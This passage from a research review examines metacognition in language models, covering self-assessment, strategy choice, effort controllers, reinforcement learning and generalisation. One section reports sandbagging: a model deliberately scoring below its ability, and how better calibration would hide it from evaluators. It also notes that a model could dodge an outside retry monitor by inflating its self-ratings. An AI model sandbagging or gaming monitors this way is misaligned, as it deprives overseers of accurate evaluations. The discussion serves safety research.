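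By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. Control worked tolerably well, since every model's decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success it stated. The fault was in monitoring, because those stated chances were too high.

The models that improved did so mainly by declining more contracts; they barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones makes 2.5 cents per contract. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 60% and 35%, it makes 12.5 cents. Perfect foresight would earn 50 cents. Declining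 at random would not have helped, because caution raises profit only when the model's confidence carries some information about which tasks it can solve.

All these tasks had solutions, so the contracts test only whether a model recognises its own limits. Recognising that a question lacks necessary information is a different skill. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should say "I don't know" and refer the case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or key information about the patient is missing. Some questions in Kim and colleagues' medical test lacked such information, but the test listed "seek more information" as an option. A patient typing a question into a chatbot is unlikely to offer that option, so the model would have to suggest it unprompted.

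Cao and colleagues' program can't abstain. Its classifier predicts whether the current answer is right, not whether another attempt would help, so on an impossible problem the program presumably uses up all its retries and still gives an answer. Nelson and Narens's account of memory, which inspired the program, allows a search to end without an answer. Adding this option would be simple, but to choose when to use it, the model would have to distinguish problems it might solve on the next attempt from problems it never will.

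Training models to admit ignorance would solve only part of this problem. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that a model that said "I don't know" would have avoided copying a published riddle, but it would not have used its knowledge of which riddles were published. The better response was to check the riddle against that knowledge and pick another.

### What a coherent trace tells the user

A coherent reasoning trace is weak evidence that the method suits the problem, because a model can carry out an unsuitable method in clear, orderly steps. In Li and colleagues' collection, the models' wrong answers were almost as logically coherent as their right ones.

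Visible second thoughts are also an unreliable sign that a model is correcting a failing approach. When Luo and colleagues let parallel attempts share summaries, QwQ-32B became more accurate while using 16.4% fewer of the phrases that usually mark a change of mind. o4-mini reflected at length on the lily-pad riddle without changing anything.

A check that doesn't depend on the trace is more useful. A user can substitute the answer back into the problem, run the code, or ask for a solution by another method in a new conversation. Agreement between fresh attempts is better evidence against random slips than against a mistake the model makes every time. If an attempt has clearly gone wrong, the results on poor openings give some reason to start again instead of asking the model to continue.

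### Would better metacognition make models safer?

One argument for metacognition is that an agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can ask for help before it does something expensive or irreversible. Liu and colleagues add that people could better judge when to rely on a model if it reported its uncertainty accurately, and that a model aware of the limits of its knowledge would make fewer things up. On this view, metacognition is useful precisely in situations that training has not prepared a model for, because the model could recognise that its usual approach might not work.

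However, the ability to predict failure would also help a model, or a person misusing one, to do harm. Barkan and colleagues consider an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where a failed attempt may lead to detection. An agent that can predict which attempts will fail can avoid them, which makes it more dangerous than an overconfident agent with the same technical skill.

Their second example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model wants to score exactly 50 out of 100. It picks 50 questions it expects to answer correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If it is overconfident and gets only 35 of those 50 right, it misses its target by 15 points. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice, but better calibration would remove that clue.

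Ackerman (2026), in the conference version of *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, also warns that metacognition allows an agent to hide its intentions and deceive. These objections show that better metacognition makes a model more effective at whatever it is doing, not that it would be harmful overall. Its effect on safety therefore depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

Whether self-assessment improves safety also depends on who receives the signal. The clinical system is safer because its doubt reaches a doctor who can act on it, whereas the sandbagging model uses its self-knowledge privately. This suggests that much of the safety benefit comes from honest reporting, which better self-assessment makes possible but doesn't guarantee. An outside program like Cao and colleagues' takes the decision to retry out of the model's direct control, but it still relies on the model's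 ratings, so a model could avoid being questioned by rating every answer highly. Even an honest model would give high ratings to the errors it makes consistently, so its overseers would need some checks that don't depend on its self-ratings.

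## Prompting and training models to choose better

The strongest models in the census of reasoning did better when given instructions taken from successful traces, and Cao and colleagues raised accuracy with a program that retries when the model's own ratings are low. Researchers have also tried to improve the choice of strategy directly. Their methods differ mainly in where the choice happens, which can be in the model's response to its prompt, in a router that sends each problem to a method, in the model's weights, or in a controller that intervenes while the model is reasoning.

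Any of these methods can raise a model's score without improving its choice of strategy. A new prompt may just make the model write more, and training may make it better at every strategy. Making several attempts can also raise accuracy without any selection. If three strategies are each right on 60% of problems, independently of one another, at least two of them are right on about 65%, so a majority vote gains five points using three times the compute. A method that chooses well should therefore beat the best single strategy given the same compute, and ideally match a vote among all the strategies while using less.

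### Naming a strategy first

Prompting a model to choose a strategy takes less work than training it to. *Strategic Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with three steps: find the methods that could solve the problem, select the most efficient and practical one, and solve the problem with it. In the paper's example, the model has to add up all integers s with −26 < s < 24. There are 49 of these, from −25 to 23. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model pairs numbers from the two ends, which gives 24 pairs that each add up to −2. It then mistakes the middle number for 0 instead of −1, and answers −48. With the new prompt, it chooses the formula for the sum of an arithmetic series and gets 49/2 × (−25 + 23) = −49. Pairing would have worked too, but the formula gave the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

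With Llama 3 8B, the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points over eight tests. Two tests supply most of this: GSM8K, where accuracy went from 52.1% to 73.2%, and a test of tracking shuffled objects, where it went from 44.3% to 68.4%. The average gain on the other six was 1.7 points. The GSM8K figure also starts from a low base. Liu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, got about 80% from Llama 3 8B with ordinary strategies and eight solved examples in the prompt. (Wang and colleagues used a version adapted for Chinese, which may explain part of the difference.)

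The improvement may not come from choosing a strategy. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the full prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 29.1% to 33.6%. A prompt that used headings but only gave the model a role, with no instruction to choose a strategy, reached 32.3%.

The strategy prompt made responses about 50% longer on average, so a fair comparison would be with a vote over a few ordinary chains of thought. With Llama, voting matched or beat the strategy prompt on three of the eight tests. On GSM8K, voting did worse than a single chain, which is unusual and suggests that the set-up was unfavourable to voting.

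Wang and colleagues found that larger models benefited less from the prompt and more often named a suitable method without it. The prompt is now mostly of historical interest, since later models tend to do this already.

### Choosing again at every step

A strategy chosen at the start can't take account of what the model finds later. *Chain of Mindset* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) lets a model choose one of four modes at each step. The spatial mode draws a picture with an image generator, and the convergent mode makes a single focused deduction. The divergent mode explores two to five approaches in parallel, and the algorithmic mode writes and runs code. Each mode works in a fresh context. One filter passes the mode only the relevant parts of the earlier work, and a second sends back a summary.

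In one problem, the model has to work out how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were the head of a body. It starts in spatial mode and gets a diagram in which an arm is about 3.5 times the size of the head. It then identifies "head size" as ambiguous and switches to convergent mode, where it selects the Sun's radius, 696,340 km. In algorithmic mode, it multiplies the radius by 3.5 to get 2,437,190 km.

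The paper counts this as correct, but the arm should be twice as long, because the diagram's unit for measuring the body was the height of a head, which corresponds to the Sun's diameter. The model switched modes at sensible moments but made a mistake while working in one of them.

Across six sets of problems, from competition mathematics to mazes, a 32B Qwen model averaged 63.3% with this system, compared with 57.4% with plain chain of thought and 58.3% with a method that picks a strategy once, at the start. The lead over choosing once falls from 5.0 points to 3.3 without AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. A version of the model that had the same code and image tools but no separate modes averaged 56.4%, so access to tools doesn't explain the gain.

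It is less clear what does explain the gain. When Jiang and colleagues removed the filters, the average fell to 55.0%, below plain chain of thought. Removing any single mode lowered it less. Without the divergent mode, the system solved five fewer of the 30 AIME problems, but the full system had used that mode on only three of them, so some of the loss must come from chance or from side effects of changing the prompt. The system also uses about 28,400 tokens per problem, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test how well a vote among ordinary attempts would do with the same number of tokens.

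### Sending each problem to a method

A router chooses the strategy in place of the model that solves the problem. *Plan Before Solving* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran four strategies on about 13,000 mathematics problems: reasoning in words, writing a program, calling tools, and combining several attempts. It gave each strategy one score per problem, based on correctness, quality of reasoning and efficiency, and turned the four scores into probabilities. It then trained a small language model to predict these probabilities from the problem alone.

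The router runs only the top strategy if its probability is high and well ahead of the next. If the top probability is high but the second is close, it runs both. If no probability is high, it runs all four and takes a vote. Suppose "high" means at least 0.4 and "well ahead" means by at least 0.08. The router then runs one strategy for probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, two for 0.43, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.09, and all four for 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20.

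With two strategies, the votes can only agree or tie, and the router settles ties in favour of the strategy with the higher probability. As described, the second run can therefore change the result only when the first produces no usable answer.

These are the results for a 7B Qwen model trained for mathematics:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason in words | 78.1% | 21.2% |
| Always write a program | 84.8% | 30.4% |
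| Always use tools | 69.4% | 41.4% |
| Router, one strategy only | 76.0% | 28.6% |
| Router, one or two strategies | 75.8% | 32.2% |
| Full router, with voting | 86.7% | 46.2% |

When the router could run only one strategy, it did worse on both tests than the best fixed strategy. Nearly all its advantage appeared once it could run all four strategies and vote. Qi and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is voting on every problem without a router. They do include a "hybrid" method, but it scored 24.0% on GSM8K, far too low for a vote among strategies that each score at least 69%.

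The router's running time is also hard to judge. Qi and colleagues report that the full router took 5.6 seconds per problem and the one-strategy version took 6.3, even though the full router often runs four strategies. They also report that the top probability on MATH500 was mostly below 0.2, which can't be right because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 must be at least 0.25.

Results on other problem sets were mixed. On SVAMP, a set of school word problems, the full router scored 91.8% and the best fixed strategy 85.7%, but on AQuA the router scored only 42.1%, compared with 47.2% for the best fixed strategy.

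### Rewarding good choices

SMART trains a model to choose between three strategies: chain of thought, breaking the problem into smaller questions, and writing a program. The model picks one, solves the problem, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When it gets a wrong answer, it tries a different strategy. If that works, the training data record the successful strategy as though the model had chosen it first. SMART then trains the model on these records and repeats the cycle.

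In one problem, Brian has 20 video games and loses 5, and Bobby has 5 fewer than three times the number Brian has left. The model first wrote a program that calculated 3 × 20 − 5 − 5 = 50. It then tried chain of thought and correctly got 3 × 15 − 5 = 40. After five rounds of training, it used chain of thought first and got 40.

But a program could have solved this problem. This one subtracted the lost games in the wrong place, and 3 × (20 − 5) − 5 would have been correct. The reward is the same whether the strategy was a poor choice or was carried out badly, so some strategies will get credit for a second try that succeeded by luck. Over many problems the luck should average out, provided the strategies differ in how well they suit each kind of problem.

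Training raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 40.4% with its best single strategy to 55.6%. Much of this gain came from better execution. When Liu and colleagues made the trained model use chain of thought for every problem, it scored 49.7%, compared with 40.0% before training. That leaves 5.9 points for choosing between strategies, which may be an overestimate. Writing programs was the model's best strategy and improved the most in training, so always writing a program might have scored higher than 49.7%. The paper doesn't report that result, or the result of a vote among the three strategies.

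The gains were mostly limited to the kind of problem used in training. On SVAMP and ASDiv, a similar set, three trained models scored between 0.8 points below and 2.9 points above their best untrained strategy. The same models gained 3.5 to 15.2 points on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding two options, answering immediately and declaring a problem unsolvable. Neither helped, because the training examples were too unevenly spread among the options. Training a model only on its successes gives it few examples of problems it should have declined.

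### Controlling how long a model thinks

Much recent work described as metacognition trains models to allocate effort but not to choose a strategy. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to supervise a larger reasoning model, whose weights were left unchanged. After the first paragraph of reasoning, the controller reads each new paragraph and picks one of four actions: let the model continue, tell it to keep only the essential steps, tell it to go to the answer with minimal reasoning, or tell it to conclude now. None of these actions suggests a different method, so if the model is using the wrong formula, the controller can shorten its reasoning but cannot tell it to try another formula.

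The controller learns from groups of eight attempts at the same problem. Let L be the length of an attempt, and let Lmin and Lmax be the shortest and longest lengths among the attempts that got the answer right. The reward is

right answer: 1 + 0.5 × (Lmax − L) / (Lmax − Lmin)

wrong answer: −1

(If all the correct attempts are equally long, there is no bonus.) Training makes the controller's actions more likely when an attempt earned more than the group's average, and less likely when it earned less. Here is a made-up example with four attempts:

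| Length in tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, all four right: reward | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Compared with the average | +0.225 | +0.125 | −0.075 | −0.275 |
| Hard problem, only the longest two right: reward | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Compared with the average | −1.125 | −1.125 | +1.375 | +0.875 |

Training discourages the 3,000-token attempt on the easy problem and encourages it on the hard one. The controller has to learn which problem is hard from how the attempts turn out, because it receives no difficulty labels.

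This reward can favour short attempts over more accurate long ones, although Wen and colleagues describe it as one that doesn't trade correctness for stopping early. Suppose short attempts are right with probability p and earn the full bonus when they are, while long attempts are right with probability r and earn no bonus. A short attempt earns 1.5p − (1 − p) = 2.5p − 1 on average, and a long one earns r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. The short attempt therefore earns more whenever p > 0.8r, which means its accuracy can be up to a fifth lower in relative terms. If long attempts are right 90% of the time, short ones earn more on average if they are right more than 72% of the time.

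They tried five combinations of the three numbers in the reward, each of which implies a different break-even point:

| Short answer preferred if its accuracy is at least | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% of the long answer's | 82.0% | 1,284 | 59.0% | 2,053 |
| 75% | 85.8% | 1,553 | 71.1% | 2,545 |
| 80% (the setting they chose) | 88.0% | 1,644 | 74.7% | 3,036 |
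| 83% | 88.8% | 1,739 | 76.1% | 3,175 |
| 86% | 90.8% | 1,921 | 77.6% | 4,162 |
| No controller | 85.2% | 2,857 | 73.5% | 7,279 |

AMC is a set of American competition problems. On both tests, accuracy and length rise together as the break-even point rises, as the algebra predicts. The pattern does not hold on AIME 2024, where the chosen setting scored 56.7%, the other four scored between 31% and 44%, and the model without a controller scored 50.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the chosen setting's lead may well be luck.

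Before training, the controller told the reasoning model to be brief at nearly every opportunity. On the hardest MATH500 problems, training raised the share of "continue" decisions from 0.6% to 77.2%, so most of what the controller learned was when not to intervene. Larger models did worse as untrained controllers. GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.2 and three others all lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on MATH500 and AMC, and several cut its reasoning short on difficult problems, possibly because a strong model misjudges how much thinking a weaker one needs.

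### A controller on unfamiliar models

Wen and colleagues trained their controller on 7,500 mathematics problems with a single 7B reasoning model. They then attached it to models it had never supervised, and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as well as on AMC:

| Reasoning model | AMC accuracy | AMC length | LiveCodeBench accuracy | LiveCodeBench length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
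| Qwen3 8B | 78.8% to 81.9% | −49% | 64.7% to 65.0% | −34% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.9% to 84.3% | −54% | 72.6% to 74.7% | −33% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 67.5% to 68.7% | −58% | 41.5% to 43.1% | −65% |

The accuracy gains are small (on AMC, 1.2 points is a single problem), but the outputs are much shorter in every row, even counting the controller's own output. The time per problem also fell by about half or more when both models shared one processor. The benefits transferred to new models and from mathematics to programming, though not in every case. A 32B model's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, again a difference of one problem.

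The controlled model therefore does at least as well as the same model without the controller, with roughly half the output. ASAG, a simpler method that uses the model's confidence and attention patterns to decide when to stop, reached nearly the same average accuracy on the two Qwen3 models, 69.9% and 74.0% against the controller's 70.5% and 74.1%. But it shortened the output by only 31% and 27%, compared with 50% and 54% for the controller. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether using the saved tokens for a second or third attempt, and then voting, would raise accuracy.

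The ability to detect when reasoning has become repetitive or unnecessary carried over. Signs of this, such as more checking after a derivation is finished, probably look similar in algebra and programming. Knowing which method suits an unfamiliar problem may not carry over so easily, and this can't be tested with the controller's four actions.

### Learning the rules of a new game

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Like Humans*, tested transfer to tasks with different rules. They trained a 7B model that reads images to play 33 Atari video games, then tested it on 12 others left out of this training. The new games have their own goals and dangers but share the console's controls and style of graphics.

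While the agent plays, one part of it reviews recent moves and writes rules, such as how to time a move around a type of enemy. It stores up to 20 rules in memory and can delete them. Reviews begin three moves apart, and the gap grows after each one until it reaches 15 moves. A second part uses the stored rules to choose moves. After every 100 moves, the system also updates the model's weights. It generates eight choices for each of a set of past situations and rewards those that match the most common one, without using the game's score.

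The full agent had the best score, or tied for it, on nine of the 12 new games. The model with only the initial training was best on one. The full agent scored 12,000 on *Battle Zone*, compared with 5,000 for the model with only the initial training, and 5,600 on *Crazy Climber*, compared with 1,100. On *Air Raid*, *Ice Hockey* and *Skiing*, at least one general model with no Atari training did better than the full agent.

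Updating the weights without the written rules made the agent worse than the trained model on at least seven of the 12 games, probably because the reward reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in confidence that tracks consistency. The model's most common choice is presumably a better guide when the rules are in memory. Using the rules without updating the weights helped on some games, such as *Berzerk*, and hurt on others, such as *Carnival*.

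The nine wins call for caution because the main results have no error bars, and Atari scores can vary a great deal between plays of the same game. Li and colleagues also compared review schedules on five of the 12 supposedly unseen games, and the main results use the winning schedule's scores. On *Carnival*, the other schedules scored between 300 and 540, against 2,660 for the winner and 600 for the model with no reviews. If they chose the schedule from these scores, they tuned the method on some of its test games, even though those games were new to the model.

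The agent also uses much more computation than the model it beats. A version that voted on each move without writing rules or changing its weights would have been a useful comparison. The result concerns learning new strategies at least as much as choosing among old ones, since the agent has to discover what works in each game before it can choose.

### Should agents learn to control their own learning?

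People designed the list of strategies in SMART, the reward in MetaCtrl and the review schedule of the Atari agent. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that such human-designed arrangements, which they call extrinsic metacognition, won't be enough for agents that keep improving themselves. An agent with intrinsic metacognition would judge its own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and revise those decisions based on its progress.

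They give two reasons why fixed arrangements should fail. The first is that the agent's tasks change. STaR, for instance, trains a model on its own reasoning whenever the answer is right. This works for arithmetic, where a program can check answers, but not for skills that have no answer key. The second is that the agent itself changes. If it becomes better at producing solutions than at judging them, a training loop that relies on its judgements will stop working.

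Liu and van der Schaar's most favourable example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager keeps a library of skills it has learned and proposes its own next tasks, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum. But it never changes how it learns, and Liu and van der Schaar say that few systems, if any, change how they learn.

The two reasons show that someone or something must revise the arrangements as tasks and abilities change. They don't show that it must be the agent. People could replace a reward that has stopped working, as they do now, and the question is then whether they can keep up at a reasonable cost. A separate controller is another possibility. MetaCtrl worked with several models without retraining any of them, and its developers can inspect or replace it without touching the model that solves the problems. (It governs reasoning, though,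 and a controller for learning would face a harder job, because the effects of a decision may take much longer to appear.)

Poor self-assessment is a more immediate obstacle. In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, several models grew more confident as they worked on tasks they were failing. If an agent like that planned its own training, it might skip the practice it needs. Liu and van der Schaar accept that models misjudge what they can do, and reply that people also misjudge their own learning. People do, but students have teachers and exams to correct them, and both are extrinsic in the paper's own terms.

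Liu and van der Schaar themselves raise further objections to full autonomy. An agent could get stuck in a loop of practice that teaches it nothing. It could also learn to exploit flaws in its reward, or acquire goals and abilities that nobody intended, and overseers would find this harder to notice if the decisions behind its training were hidden inside the model.

They therefore favour sharing the work between people and the agent. People might set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or hand over control gradually as the agent proves reliable. Judging that reliability would require a kind of test that hardly exists yet. Someone would have to assign copies of the agent different ways of learning the same task, then check whether the one the agent chose for itself was among the best.

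## Whether choosing among known strategies carries over to new kinds of problem

MetaCtrl's controller, trained on mathematics, also worked on programming, while SMART's gains were mostly limited to the kind of problem it was trained on. Problems can be new in different ways, though. A solver may have to apply a known strategy to a harder case, combine strategies it knows, or find one it hasn't been taught.

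### A harder case, a combination and a new strategy

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested these three demands separately. They wrote 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics, with a program to compute the answers. Each generator is meant to call for a single strategy and has a difficulty setting, such as the number of sides of a polygon. The researchers can therefore train a model on one set of problems and test it on another that differs in a known way:

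| Demand | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Combination | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials |
| New strategy | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the n-letter words that three letters can make, with n − 1 copies of each |

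In the combination example, the polynomials are x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is the common factor, x² + 1.

In the new-strategy example, a solver can solve the training problem by adding up cases: 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. In the test problem, the number of cases grows with n, but the limit on copies rules out only the three words that repeat one letter n times. There are 3ⁿ words without the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

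Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions would have solved the training problem too. Of the 243 possible five-letter words, 11 have too many c's, 51 too many a's and 51 too many t's, which again leaves 130. This technique is standard and almost certainly appears in the pretraining data of any large language model, so "new" in OMEGA means absent from the extra training that Sun and colleagues gave the model. A model that fails may be able to use the strategy but not select it.

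### What carried over in OMEGA

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7B Qwen model on 1,000 problems per experiment. To test it on harder problems, they trained it on only the two easiest levels. On logic grid puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 on harder puzzles. On geometry problems, accuracy started below 15% and rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on harder problems. On highest common factor problems, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

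To test combinations, the researchers trained the model on two skills separately and then tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the single skills often passed 69%. On the combined problems it mostly rose by 6 points or less, and not at all when the skills were common factors and polynomial roots. Even a model that combined skills perfectly would solve only 49% of the combined problems if it got each skill right 70% of the time, independently. Two other pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these pairs with a related one made the gain much smaller, and replacing both often eliminated it.

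On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy after training was close to zero in most of the seven settings. One setting improved by 10 points, but the traces showed the model still using the old method, which worked on the simpler variants.

The most interesting result is for problems about the rank of a matrix, which measures how many of its rows are independent of each other. Training raised accuracy on the familiar matrix problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on those that called for a different approach. The model therefore had some workable method before training and often failed to use it afterwards. This looks a lot like Luchins's extinction puzzle, with reinforcement learning in place of the practice puzzles. However, it is only one setting, and the researchers single it out because the untrained model did unusually well there.

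Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with no extra training. All four had nearly perfect accuracy on the easiest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the hardest, even though the solutions would have fitted within the models' output limits. In about 38% of the wrong responses at the lowest level, the model had reached the right answer and then rejected it.

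DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions to the matrix problems show a shift in strategy from calculating the answer to guessing it as the problems get harder. Calculation fell from about 65% of the trace at the easiest level to less than 40% at level 7. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the higher levels, so careless arithmetic doesn't explain the decline. Sun and colleagues call the shift a reluctance to do the work. By Lieder and Griffiths's formula, guessing could be reasonable if a long calculation would probably have failed, but we can't tell from the traces whether it would have.

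Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model announcement, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that the model was better at exploring unfamiliar environments and learned how to do so more efficiently. These scores make it very unlikely that OMEGA's failures in 2025 mark a fixed limit. But neither test separates the three demands, so the scores don't show whether current models find new strategies or have become very good at applying and combining old ones.

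### General procedures or wide coverage

There are two common explanations of why language models can do so many things. The first is that they learn general procedures in training and apply them wherever they fit. If so, people who call models "just pattern matchers" will underestimate them on new tasks. The second is that training covers so much that few tasks are really new to the models. In that case, a model chooses a method because the problem resembles ones it has seen, and it chooses badly when the problem is unlike anything in its training.

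Networks can learn general procedures. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. It memorised its training sums quickly, and much later it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. The researchers found that it was turning numbers into rotations around a circle, a method that works for every pair. But this network never had to decide whether a problem called for addition, so we can't learn much from it about how models choose a strategy.

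Both explanations predict high accuracy on familiar problems and lower accuracy on hard ones, so a drop in accuracy does little to distinguish them. Suppose a model has a general procedure and gets each step right 99% of the time. It will solve 90% of 10-step problems, 37% of 100-step problems and fewer than 1% of 500-step problems. This would look like a failure to generalise beyond the training data, even though the model used the right procedure throughout.

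The explanations disagree where a problem's appearance and its requirements come apart:

| | If models apply general procedures | If models rely on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Looks strange, but a common method works | Mostly succeeds | Often fails |
| Looks familiar, but the usual method fails | Notices and switches | Uses the usual method |
| Needs two known methods together | Succeeds if it has both | Succeeds if training included similar combinations |

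Evidence on the top row mostly favours general procedures. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its addition mechanism to predict the year in an academic citation, and frontier models mostly handled competition problems whose format researchers had scrambled. Evidence on the middle row mostly favours coverage, since eight of the nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* often treated straightforward questions as trick questions. Evidence on combinations also favours coverage, at least for small models. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers failed on sums of functions they had learned, and OMEGA's 7B model gained little on problems that combined skills.

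These results fit together if models learn fairly general procedures but learn when to use them from whatever the training covered. The procedures would then carry over further than the choice among them. The steering-vector experiments also support this account, because they showed that the mechanism that carries out a move can be separate from the signal that triggers it. If the account is right, telling a model the right strategy should recover much of the accuracy it loses on unfamiliar problems. This could be tested in OMEGA by adding "count everything, then subtract the exceptions" to the counting problem. If accuracy didn't recover, the model would either lack the strategy or be unable to carry it out.

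Either explanation is hard to refute using a model trained on most of the internet, because any success could come from a similar problem in the training data, and any failure could come from an error in carrying out a general procedure. A cleaner test needs a task whose solution did not exist when the training data was collected.

### Does reinforcement learning create strategies?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a reasoning model strategies that its base model lacks. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model itself produces, so it has to start from what the model already does at least occasionally. Much of the evidence on whether it can go further depends on a measure called pass@k.

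Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems in a test. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70% of the problems with a probability of 90% per attempt and can no longer solve the rest at all:

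| Attempts (k) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt and clearly worse if it gets 20.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossover for several model families and reinforcement learning algorithms, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but their base models overtook them at large k. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve, whereas distillation can add new reasoning patterns from the teacher. The results from the hybrid models described earlier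 are consistent with this, since steering a base model recovered most of the benefit of reinforcement learning but little of that from distillation.

Pass@1 measures how well a model does when it has to choose a strategy itself, while pass@k at large k is closer to a measure of its repertoire. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning narrows the selection gap but also shrinks the repertoire. This usually helps a user who wants one good answer, but it is less helpful to a researcher who can check thousands of attempts.

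When k is large, a model is also more likely to succeed by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A base model whose answers vary more than the trained model's gets more problems right by luck, even if it has no strategy that the trained model lacks. Guessing can't explain the whole result, because the crossover also appeared in programming, where a random program hardly ever passes its tests.

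The more serious difficulty is deciding what it means for a strategy to be "already in" the base model. A language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text. If a strategy needs five unusual moves, and the base model makes each one 1% of the time when it should, it would make all five about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each move to 50%, the full strategy appears in about 3% of attempts. Nobody would ever have seen the base model use this strategy, yet one could still say that training only made an existing strategy more likely.

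Replies to Yue and colleagues argue that the limit depends on how the training is done. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion to theirs when training follows a curriculum, usually with easier problems before harder ones. The order could matter because training of the kind used for MetaCtrl and OMEGA compares several attempts at the same problem, and when all of them fail there is nothing to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail more than 99% of the time. Training on easier problems first can raise the success rate before the model reaches the hard ones.

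Another reply, the 2025 paper *ProRL*, argues that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do if it runs long enough. Sun and colleagues cite it as suggesting that training helps most where the base model is weak, but report no such consistent pattern in OMEGA. OMEGA's experiments are weak evidence against either reply because they used a 7B model and 1,000 problems at a time. Sun and colleagues themselves propose trying a curriculum next, and a controller that would detect when the usual strategy stalls and search for another.

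On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning on 2025 models seems to have worked mostly by making them more likely to use strategies they already had. This is weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the models of late 2026. Those runs may have chained together many small improvements of the five-move kind.

### A proof that nobody could have copied

Unproved mathematical results are an obvious place to look for new strategies, since a model can't have memorised their proofs. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As of 12 November, OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page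 written proof.

The proof refutes a crude version of the coverage explanation, that models can only reproduce solutions they have seen. It does not refute the subtler version, because a new proof can consist entirely of known techniques in a new arrangement. A proof of this length almost certainly relies on many known results. Specialists would have to judge from the written argument whether it also contains a new idea, because Lean checks only whether each step follows, not where it came from.

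How a system found a proof doesn't determine whether the proof is original, because a wide search can produce either a new idea or a rearrangement of old ones. When a checker is available, search can also make up for very poor choices of strategy. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a valid proof, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, picking one of those attempts at random would give only a 0.1% chance of getting a valid proof.

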